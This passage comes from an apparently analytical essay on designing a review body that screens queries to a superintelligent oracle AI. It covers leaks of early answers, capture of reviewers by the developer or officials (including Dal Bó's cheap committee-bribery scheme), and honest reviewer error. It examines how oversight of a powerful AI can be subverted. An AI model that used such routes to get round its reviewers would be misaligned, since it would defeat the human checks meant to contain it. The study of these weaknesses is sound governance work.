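Publishing an answer to everyone at once removes the advantage of seeing it early, instead of forbidding people to use that advantage as these rules do. The British evidence supports this approach. But somebody has to check an oracle's answer for hazards first, and that person has foreknowledge for as long as the check takes. The body can keep the group of checkers small and the time short. Five people who read an answer for an hour, in a room without phones, have far fewer chances to leak it than 50 people who have it for a day.

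Statistical agencies have tried such rooms for journalists, with mixed results. At the US Department of Labor, one person used a phone during a session, and news organisations installed their own equipment, which officials could not check. The department abolished the sessions in 2020. Even a simultaneous release favours whoever has the fastest computers, since prices can adjust to a new figure in about a fifth of a second. Releasing answers while the main markets are closed would give slower readers time to think. None of these measures helps when the body cannot publish an answer, either because the answer is dangerous or because publishing it would change the outcome it predicts.

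Monitoring is therefore still necessary, and cases from 2026 show that it can work. Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger. Outsiders used trading data to flag the bets on OpenAI's products, and Roberts had described the Google winnings almost two months before prosecutors named anyone. Polymarket itself reported Van Dyke to the authorities, according to Digi24. A review body could go further by comparing unusual trades with its record of who saw each answer and when. But these are the cases that investigators noticed. Someone who made small bets through a friend's account in another country might never appear in the data, so the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

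### Gains that leave no trade

None of the rules on trading cover the official who hurried to sign the contract for the competing drug, because that official bought no shares and may even have saved taxpayers money. They wouldn't cover most diplomacy either. A government that knew another country's harvest would fail could delay a trade agreement until its partner was desperate. If the member who passed on the forecast represented that government, reporting it may have been part of the job.

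Tips are a little easier to deal with. The law covers people who trade on a tip that breaks a confidence, but investigators need a trade to look into. A reviewer who warns an old colleague not to join the drug company does him a real favour without either of them trading. Friends may exchange such favours for years without ever discussing what they expect in return.

A head start in research may be the hardest gain to police. A chemist on the panel who reads that the heart drug will fail can move a laboratory to another approach while competitors spend two more years on the old one. A mathematician who learns only that a conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it. Neither can forget the answer, and both could honestly say they had been thinking of changing direction anyway. The body could bar members from working on a subject for a year after they read an answer about it, but the people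 best able to judge a question about heart drugs mostly work on them. Many would refuse to serve on those terms, and the panel would lose expertise it needs to spot a hazardous answer.

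## Capture by companies, parties and appointing officials

Trading bans address members who use their seats for private gain, but not members who own no shares and still decide every query the way a company, a party or a minister would like. Economists have developed theories of how this happens since the 1970s, mostly by studying agencies that regulate an industry. These theories apply fairly well to an oracle, but the evidence comes from patent examiners and from drug and vaccine panels, so applying it takes more judgement.

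### One company against a hundred million people

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in a 1971 article, arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now identify it with the idea.

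His reasoning starts from how hard it is to organise. Suppose a rule earns one company $300 million and costs 100 million people $5 each. The public loses $500 million, more than the company gains. But nobody will spend a day studying the rule to save $5, while the company would spend millions to keep it. As ProMarket (2021) explains, a compact group of producers finds it easier to lobby, pay for campaigns and reward officials with jobs later. As a result, officials hear from well-informed producers and very little from the public.

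When one developer runs the only oracle, the commercial interest in its use is concentrated in a single organization, which knows which queries would make it money and which rules would block them. The people who might lose are scattered, and many will never learn that they had a stake.

### An analyst who keeps quiet

Stigler's account doesn't explain how a company influences the regulator when the legislature could pay the regulator to resist. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled this as a problem of hidden information. The company knows its costs, and the regulator sometimes learns them, but the legislature depends on the regulator's report. If the regulator reports that costs are low, the legislature cuts the company's price. If the regulator conceals the low costs, the company makes an extra profit and can share some of it with the regulator.

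The legislature can respond by paying the agency more for the report than the company would pay for silence, or by making silence less valuable. Laffont and Tirole showed that the threat of capture leads the legislature to reduce what the company has at stake. It does this by weakening the company's incentives, for example by setting a price closer to actual costs, which leaves less profit to hide. They also found that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature uninformed.

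An analyst on a review body might discover that a profitable class of queries tends to bring hazardous answers. Suppose the analyst's silence is worth $10 million to the developer. The developer can't safely hand over cash, so it offers favours such as a consulting contract, and the analyst values each dollar spent this way at 50 cents. The public would then have to offer more than $5 million for an honest report. If the developer received a flat fee for running the oracle, however many queries were approved, silence would be worth little to it, and an ordinary salary might be enough to keep the analyst honest. But a flat fee would also give the developer less reason to run the oracle well.

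### Relying on the developer to explain its own machine

A developer doesn't need to bribe reviewers who already see things as it does. Most people who understand leading AI models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. A review body would probably hire some of these people, borrow others from the companies, and ask the developer's engineers what a difficult query might reveal. After a year of this, the members may sincerely believe that the developer's worries are the serious ones and that its critics are confused.

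Research on financial regulation lends this some support. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reviews studies of people who move between government and industry. It cites Randall and Thomas, who argue that such moves may expose regulators at the Securities and Exchange Commission to cultural biases. The review also finds that the effects differ from agency to agency, so former employees won't necessarily favor the company they worked for.

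Dependence on data is harder to avoid than dependence on people. METR relied on Anthropic for evidence about the company's progress, but at least knew what it had seen. A review body that receives a selection of test results may not know what is missing, and a rule against gifts wouldn't solve that problem. The body would need its own technical staff, permission to test the oracle directly, and enough money to repeat some of the developer's experiments.

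### Buying three votes for nothing

Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters* that corrupting a committee can cost an outsider less than corrupting one official, and can even cost nothing, although there are more people to pay.

Suppose three members vote on a query, two votes are enough to approve it, and each member will lose 10 if it passes. The loss might be harm to people the member cares about. Without interference, all three would vote no. An outsider who wants the query approved now promises each of them 11, payable only if that member votes yes and the vote turns out to be decisive. A vote is decisive if changing it would change the result. Each member faces these outcomes:

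| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| Both yes | −10 | −10 |

Voting yes is never worse for a member and in one case is better, so all three vote yes and the query passes 3–0. No single vote was decisive, because the query would still have passed if any one member had voted no, so the outsider owes nothing. The members lose 30 in total. Dal Bó adds a penny for any yes vote, which makes yes the better choice in every row and costs the outsider three pennies.

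A single official with the same preferences would have held out for more than 10. Committee members accept less because none of them controls the result, and discussing the offer beforehand doesn't help unless they can bind one another to vote no. The method works on a committee of any size under any rule short of unanimity. It would therefore defeat the nine-tenths rule that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for an oracle, because if all ten members vote yes and nine votes are enough, no single vote changes the result.

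A developer could make such a promise without offering money, for example by letting it be known that it would always look after anyone whose vote saved an important project.

A secret ballot makes bribery more expensive because the outsider sees only whether the query passed. The outsider cannot pay for a decisive vote without knowing who voted yes, and has to promise certain members a payment if the query is approved. Two members must each receive more than 10 to want approval, so at 11 each the cost of the bribes rises from nothing to 22. On a nine-member body that needs five votes, it rises to 55. The body should announce only the decision, not the vote count, because Dal Bó found that an outsider who knows the count can sometimes construct cheap offers again, though these are complicated and fragile.

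Secrecy also protects members who deserve to lose their seats. Suppose a seat is worth 5 to each member. If votes are public, the appointers can dismiss whoever approved a bad query. The outsider must then pay each of the three members about 5 for a yes vote, or about 15 in total, on top of the promise about decisive votes. If votes are secret, the appointers can't tell who was responsible, so they replace everyone. The outsider must then compensate two members for a loss of 15 each, about 30 in total, so secrecy still makes capture more expensive. But if a seat is worth 30 to each member, the price is about 80 either way, and open voting has the advantage of letting honest members keep their seats. Dal Bó concludes that votes should stay secret unless members answer to people who are well informed and can punish them severely. Few outsiders could judge a query to an oracle, so this favours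 secrecy at first.

Requiring unanimity defeats the scheme completely, because every yes vote is then decisive and the outsider must pay all three members. It also gives each member a veto. Dal Bó examined a compromise in which members may first vote, in secret, to require unanimity for a particular proposal. Capture then always costs the outsider something. If all three members must agree to require unanimity, the outsider can block this by paying one of them about 10. If any one member can require it, the outsider must pay about 30, but any member who dislikes a query can stop it by requiring unanimity and voting no.

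These results are mathematical, and they assume that members trust the outsider to pay, that the outsider knows how much each member stands to lose, and that no member objects to taking the offer. Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received political benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they spent, and suggests that cheap capture may help explain this. The figure is consistent with his model, but legislators may have had other reasons to favour those groups, and an offer that is never paid out would leave investigators little evidence to find.

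### Nine members and one appointer

A committee protects against capture mostly because its members are hard to corrupt separately. Suppose a nine-member body needs five votes to approve a query, and each member independently has a 10 percent chance of being under the same outsider's influence. The chance that the outsider influences at least five members is then about 0.09 percent, or roughly 1 in 1,100.

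Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the official who appointed all nine members controls them all. The risk becomes 5 percent plus 95 percent of 0.09 percent, or about 5.1 percent. That is 57 times the earlier 0.09 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the appointer.

The usual improvements then achieve very little. Halving each member's individual risk to 5 percent, or enlarging the body to 15 members with eight votes needed, still leaves the total risk at about 5 percent. Dividing the appointments helps more. If three officials each choose three members, and each official has an independent 5 percent chance of controlling their own three, the risk falls to about 2.3 percent. Someone who controls one official's appointees still needs only two more votes.

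These percentages are invented, but a designer choosing between vetting the members more strictly and reducing one official's power over them should usually reduce the official's power first.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The best evidence on whether the prospect of a later job influences officials' decisions comes from the US patent office, where many examiners leave after a few years to work for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. The examiner's name appears on the correspondence about each application, so a firm knows who granted its client a patent.

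*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who moved to a firm had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents than they granted to other firms, after adjusting for differences such as the type of technology. Overall, 63 of every 100 applications typically succeeded, and the future employer got roughly 8 to 12 more patents per 100 applications than it otherwise would have.

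Several results suggest that patent examiners favoured their future employers at least partly because they hoped to be hired, and not only because they liked the firms' work. The same examiners were more generous to other firms near the one that eventually hired them, as we would expect if they hoped to work in that city but didn't yet know where. They also favoured firms near the universities they had attended before they examined any patents, whereas examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Examiners favoured future employers more strongly in years when firms were hiring. The patents involved later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that weaker inventions got through.

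The office assigned applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't have picked out easy ones to please a firm. Supervisors had to approve junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this check as mostly a rubber stamp, since supervisors were busy and had a stake in their unit's output. A review body that relied on a senior member to check its staff's work could have the same problem.

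Tabakovic and Wollmann note that a tacit understanding would leave the same pattern in the data as an explicit deal. They add that a mandatory waiting period before examiners can join a firm could discourage good people from becoming examiners, and that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. This trade-off would be worse for an oracle, because someone who understands it may have only a handful of possible employers, one of which would be the company under review.

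### Payments to members of drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether to approve new drugs. These panels only advise, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that 88 percent of the agency's actions agreed with the votes at 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. Some of this agreement must come from cases where the right answer was obvious. Still, a company that could sway the panel would often have much of what it needed to win approval.

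*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds of members with no ties. For example, a member who would vote in the company's favour 60 percent of the time without ties would do so about 69 percent of the time with an exclusive tie, and about 88 percent of the time with a seat on its advisory board alone.

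FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like those with no ties. According to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016), those who had received fees from both sides were less likely to favour the company. Perhaps an expert whom everyone wants to hire doesn't need to please any one firm. This is reassuring for drug panels, because drug companies have rivals. But if one developer owned the only superintelligent oracle, nearly every industry tie that mattered would be to that developer alone.

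Other studies of FDA advisory committees reached different conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reports only a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. After a law effectively removed conflicted members from the panels, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up, the opposite of what the law's supporters would have expected. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on how conflicts relate to members' votes.

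The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. In the studies reviewed, those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the FDA has given less attention to the patient and consumer representatives on its panels than to the scientists, although drug companies support some of the organisations these representatives belong to. A review body that added a patients' advocate to balance its engineers would therefore need to check who funds the advocate's charity.

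None of these studies assigned ties at random. A company may invite experts onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug, so the 4.97 figure probably overstates the effect of the appointment itself.

### The American vaccine committee

An official who can replace a panel's members may not need to influence them. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The panel recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and most private health plans must pay for those it recommends. Kennedy presented the removals as a remedy for capture by companies, saying that the old members had been a "rubber stamp" for the industry's profits (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge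 blocks changes*).

The new panel voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children to 11 without a panel vote. The government argued in court that the panel was purely advisory and that Kennedy could act without it. An appointing official can thus use a friendly panel for support and ignore it when a vote would be inconvenient.

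The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, relying on a law that requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced and free of inappropriate influence. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, finding that only six of the panel's fifteen members appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. He also suspended the panel's votes and the cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule. In Telegraph India's *US judge upends health secretary Robert Kennedy's overhaul of childhood vaccine policies*, Noel Brewer, whom Kennedy had removed from the panel, said that people had begun to ignore it but "its proclamations still had legal heft".

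The ruling undid the votes but did not produce a working panel. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that by early October the committee had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third. The government appealed only the part of the order about appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed a judge to block the appointees, so the block may be overturned even if the finding about balance stands.

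The FDA approved a new kind of flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that insurers do not have to cover it without the committee's recommendation, and that some people had to pay for it themselves.

Each side in this dispute accused the other's panel of capture. A fair-balance rule gave a court some way to judge one of the charges, but the ruling took nine months. A review body whose members lost their seats in the same way could approve many queries in that time, and people would still know the answers even if a judge later cancelled the approvals.

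### What American law now says about dismissal

Congress used to protect members of some agencies by letting the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 it overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the Federal Trade Commission (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The president no longer has to give a reason for dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

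The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of the long tradition of independent national banking. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) suggests that the exception may be unique. Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court did not directly decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants from removal, though the ruling invites arguments that it cannot.

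If Congress created a review body and gave it power to stop a developer's queries, the body would very probably exercise executive power, and it could hardly claim a tradition like the central bank's. The president could then dismiss all nine members at once, even if they had long or staggered terms. The president could gain something even without appointing loyal replacements, because a body with too few members to vote can't refuse or approve anything, and the president could choose when to fill it again.

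Congress could try to keep the body outside the rule. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and gave the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples. A judge who approved queries, somewhat like search warrants, might therefore be safer from dismissal than a commissioner. A panel that only advised might also escape the ruling, but being advisory did not protect the vaccine committee's members. Congress may now be unable to make an American public body independent of the president. A private body would be bound by its charter and answer to its funders, and an international one would be exposed to governments that buy the votes of smaller states.

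### Why the charge of capture is often too easy

ProMarket has also published a critique arguing that Stigler "overclaims" because he wrote as if industries acquired regulation as a rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), say people allege capture too readily. They would ask an accuser to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and caused this shift. Showing that a decision pleases a company is not enough to meet this test, because companies sometimes want what is good for everyone.

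Their standard may be too demanding for an oracle. Reviewers who had absorbed the developer's outlook could serve its interests for years without the developer intending it. Even the patent study, among the most careful in the field, does not show intent by the firms. But the standard does rule out a lot of weak reasoning, such as inferring capture from a member's old job.

Some evidence also counts against capture. Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge that earlier research mostly failed to find it among bank examiners. Law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission have tended to hire the agency's harsher lawyers, and future employers may value proof of skill more than friendliness. This gives ambitious officials a reason to be tough.

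Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if there were no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. A review body that wrongly favoured its developer in one query out of twenty might still be far better than no review. People who conclude from Stigler that any such body is pointless overlook this comparison. For the most hazardous queries, however, one wrong approval could do more harm than the body had prevented in years of good work.

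### Amodei's proposal

The accusation came up again late in 2026, when David Sacks called a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law for the leading AI developers. Companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside tests and admit evaluators to their premises. The government could stop training that it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

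Sacks has a reasonable starting point in Stigler's theory, which allows for industries that ask for regulation. Rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 50%. Anthropic also knows more about its models than the officials who would write the rules, which is the situation Laffont and Tirole warned about.

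In the proposal's favour, much of it would bind Anthropic itself. A company that expects its models to speed up its own research has more to lose from a compulsory wait than a company further behind, and a government able to halt training could halt Anthropic's. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the industry leaders who had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support is evidence that the plan doesn't favour Anthropic over its main rivals, but it could still favour all of them over newcomers.

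The charge is unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since no law has passed and no policy has yet shifted in anyone's favour. The details of any rule would matter more than who proposed it. An exemption for small developers would address much of Sacks's complaint. The evaluators inside the companies are a harder case. They would see far more than outsiders do, but they would also work every day beside people who could explain away their findings and might later offer them a job.

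## Errors and groupthink in honest panels

A panel's members would make mistakes even if no company, party or minister could influence them. They might miss the danger in a query or see danger in a harmless one. Mathematicians have worked out when voting corrects such mistakes, and other researchers have measured how well groups of honest people decide. Nobody has tested a panel that judges questions for an oracle, so the evidence comes from groups that judged research papers, grant applications and fictional candidates.

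### Nine members who are each right 70 percent of the time

The best reason to trust a panel over a single expert is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If nine members are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time.

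When most members of a panel are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than one member chosen at random. If each member is right only 40 percent of the time, as could happen with questions that mislead most people, a majority of nine is right about 27 percent of the time.

Independence matters as much as skill. If all nine members follow the same staff briefing on half of the queries, and the briefing is also right 70 percent of the time, the panel's accuracy falls to about 80 percent. Even a panel of thousands would reach only 85 percent, because it would be no better than the briefing on half of its queries.

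Copying does less damage if each member decides separately whether to copy. Suppose members sometimes follow a respected chair who, like them, is right 70 percent of the time. If each member does so on fewer than about 29 percent of queries, a large panel will usually outvote a mistaken chair. Above that level, enlarging the panel makes it more likely to adopt the chair's mistakes.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Reviewers learn by reading the same evidence and hearing each other's arguments, which also makes them likely to make the same mistakes. A panel could protect independence by forbidding its members to talk, but they would then know less, because a toxicologist, for example, could not tell the others about a worry.

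### Dangerous queries passed, useful queries blocked

Passing a dangerous query and blocking a useful one do very different harm, but a single accuracy figure combines them. The voting rule determines how a panel trades one mistake for the other. The results below are for three reviewers who err independently and who each object to 80 percent of dangerous queries and 10 percent of useful ones.

| Objections needed to block a query | Dangerous queries that pass | Useful queries blocked |
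|---|---|---|
| One (each reviewer has a veto) | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If each of the three reviewers can veto a query, a dangerous one passes only if all three miss it, which has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a useful query also needs approval from all three, so more than a quarter of useful queries are rejected.

The better rule depends on how common dangerous queries are and how much harm they do. If 10 queries in every 1,000 are dangerous, giving each reviewer a veto stops about one more of them than requiring two objections would, but it also blocks an additional 240 or so useful queries. Vetoes are therefore worthwhile only if passing one dangerous query does more harm than blocking about 250 useful ones. That is plausible for a query about a pathogen, but much less so for one that could at worst reveal a trade secret. A review body could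 use a stricter rule for some subjects, but whoever sorted queries by subject would then have considerable power.

In this example, about 96 percent of the queries blocked under the veto rule would be useful. Most applicants who complained would be right, and reviewers might gradually stop objecting.

In theory, a larger panel can reduce both kinds of mistake. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a nine-tenths rule, under which two objections among ten reviewers would block a query. Ten reviewers with the same error rates would pass about 4 in a million dangerous queries and block 26 percent of useful ones. A shared briefing would again undo most of this protection. If all ten relied on the same briefing for a tenth of the queries, and it missed a fifth of the dangers, about 2 percent of dangerous queries would pass.

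### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three reviewers are considering a query about a new inhaled medicine. They all know the same two reasons to approve the query, and each knows a different reason to fear that the answer would help a poisoner. Each reviewer sees two reasons to approve and one to refuse, so all three vote yes, although together they know three reasons to refuse and only two to approve. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example about a criminal suspect and points out that a group could correct the mistake by sharing all its evidence.

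Experiments suggest that groups often fail to pool what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the others had only four good points each. In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83 percent of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. The members of each group still had all the information between them, and the experimenters had warned them that their information might differ, but only 18 percent of these groups chose A.

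Stasser and Titus had expected members to share more if they disagreed at the start, so they gave some groups information that split support between the other two candidates. This did not help. Of those groups, 12 percent chose A, compared with 24 percent of the groups whose information favoured one rival, a difference that could easily be chance. After the discussions, members remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had already known.

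Later studies mostly found the same thing. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different pieces of the information. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, 23 of 44 groups found the right candidate for a university post. It may have helped that participants knew that only one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally.

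*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a facilitator helps groups make better decisions. In the experiment, 281 groups of five people had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Thirty-one percent of groups without a facilitator chose the best city, compared with 30 percent of those with a human facilitator and 23 percent of those with the AI model GPT-4o in that role. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The AI facilitator did get groups to mention about three more of the 30 available facts, and it raised the share of groups in which everyone contributed a new fact from 39 to 61 percent.

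Groups often chose badly partly because they did not use the facts they had. If the groups without a facilitator had just counted the good and bad points that came up, 60 percent would have chosen the best city, twice as many as did. A panel could therefore make a bad decision even if its chair carefully collected every reviewer's worries. Its members might not notice, since more than three-quarters of the participants would have chosen to repeat the task with the same group.

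These participants were strangers with ten minutes and little at stake, and specialists with a week to consider a query might do better. Some evidence also suggests that sharing facts is worth the effort. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much its members discussed facts that only one of them had known beforehand. Replacing the people with AI models might not solve the problem, because *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of models repeat many of the same failures.

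### Two committees, the same papers

Two panels that judge well should usually reach the same decision on the same case. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers in 2021, or 23 percent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 percent.

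One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted in 2021. The two reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems.

Much of this disagreement was harmless. When the organisers showed committee members the other committee's reviews, 48 percent of the replies called the paper borderline, and any cut-off will separate papers of nearly equal merit. But stricter selection would have made the choice more arbitrary. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special recognition and agreed on only three. A review body that had time for only a few queries might choose among the good ones almost at random.

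The conference's ethics checks are closer to what a review body does. Reviewers could flag a paper for concerns such as harmful applications or privacy. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. If every flag was justified and the committees spotted problems independently, each caught only about 13 percent of the papers that deserved a flag. Alternatively, many of the flags may have been mistaken. Three papers are too few to tell which explanation is right, but neither is encouraging for a panel that has to recognise danger.

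Grant reviewers also disagree a lot. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

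Choosing better reviewers might not reduce disagreement much. Subject experts disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more problems or because they got the hardest applications. Consistent habits of individual reviewers explained only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so removing reviewers with unusual habits would achieve little. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help more, but only slightly.

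*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among experts who assessed applications for European research fellowships, even before they met. The same paper cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final scores more reliable. A body that measured its success by how often members agreed after a meeting could easily overestimate the reliability of its decisions.

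Reviewers also seem better at recognising bad work than good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether weaker applications deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time, but only 33 to 35 percent for the best ones. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed papers from the conference in the 2014 experiment for seven years. Rejected papers with lower scores tended to attract fewer citations, but accepted papers' scores had no relation to their later citations. The ethics flags suggest that dangerous queries may not stand out the way bad papers do, so a review body may not be as good at recognising them.

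Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly, and still choose badly, if both accepted papers according to the number of references. A review body could send a tenth of its queries to a second panel, as NeurIPS did with papers. This would take little extra work and could reveal that the body's decisions were arbitrary, but agreement between the panels would not show that the decisions were right.

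### How much of groupthink survives

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed groupthink as a more specific explanation of how honest groups fail. In his account, members of a cohesive group suppress their doubts, pressure dissenters and mistake silence for agreement.

Janis developed the idea of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) from American foreign-policy failures, including the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had opposed the invasion in writing and later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings. Janis contrasted these cases with successes such as the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

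Janis's cases are vivid but weak as evidence, because he knew how each one had ended before he looked for groupthink in it. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions in 1998 with newly available records, and thought the presidents' political calculations explained more than Janis had allowed.

Experiments have given little support to Janis's full theory of groupthink. Matie Flowers tested two of its main elements in 1977 and found that groups considered fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions when the leader pushed a view early. Cohesion was central to Janis's theory, but whether the members were friends or strangers made no clear difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and concluded that it did not support the theory as a whole.

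Some parts of Janis's groupthink theory hold up better than others. A chair who speaks first can narrow a discussion, and people do keep useful facts to themselves. His advice that leaders withhold their opinions at first still seems sensible, and so does having members write down their judgements before they meet. It is harder to assess his suggestion that one member be appointed to argue against the group. A body that worried only about members becoming too friendly would miss much of the danger, since the participants in the Alsobay experiment had never met and most of their groups still chose the wrong city.

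Groups may also take more risk than individuals. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* found this overall tendency across 126 results from 33 articles. Earlier findings were mixed, so this is only a reason to check whether a panel approves queries that most of its members would have refused alone.

### How well experts and models judge AI research

Many queries to an oracle would concern research whose value nobody can yet measure. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement of this kind of research in *TASTE*. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores.

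Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between proposals matched their colleagues' an estimated 53 percent of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 68 percent, counting only judgements held with strong confidence. Researchers were compared only with those from other discussion pairs, so the rise does not simply reflect partners persuading each other. This result favours discussion more than the grant studies do, although some of the gain came from leaving out the less confident judgements.

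The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Even on these fairly clear cases, Baig and colleagues put agreement among researchers at only 77 percent. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

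A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and a review body could allow much more time. A deeper limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked. Still, the results are a good reason not to let any of these models screen an oracle's queries alone.

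### Judging a question before anyone knows the answer

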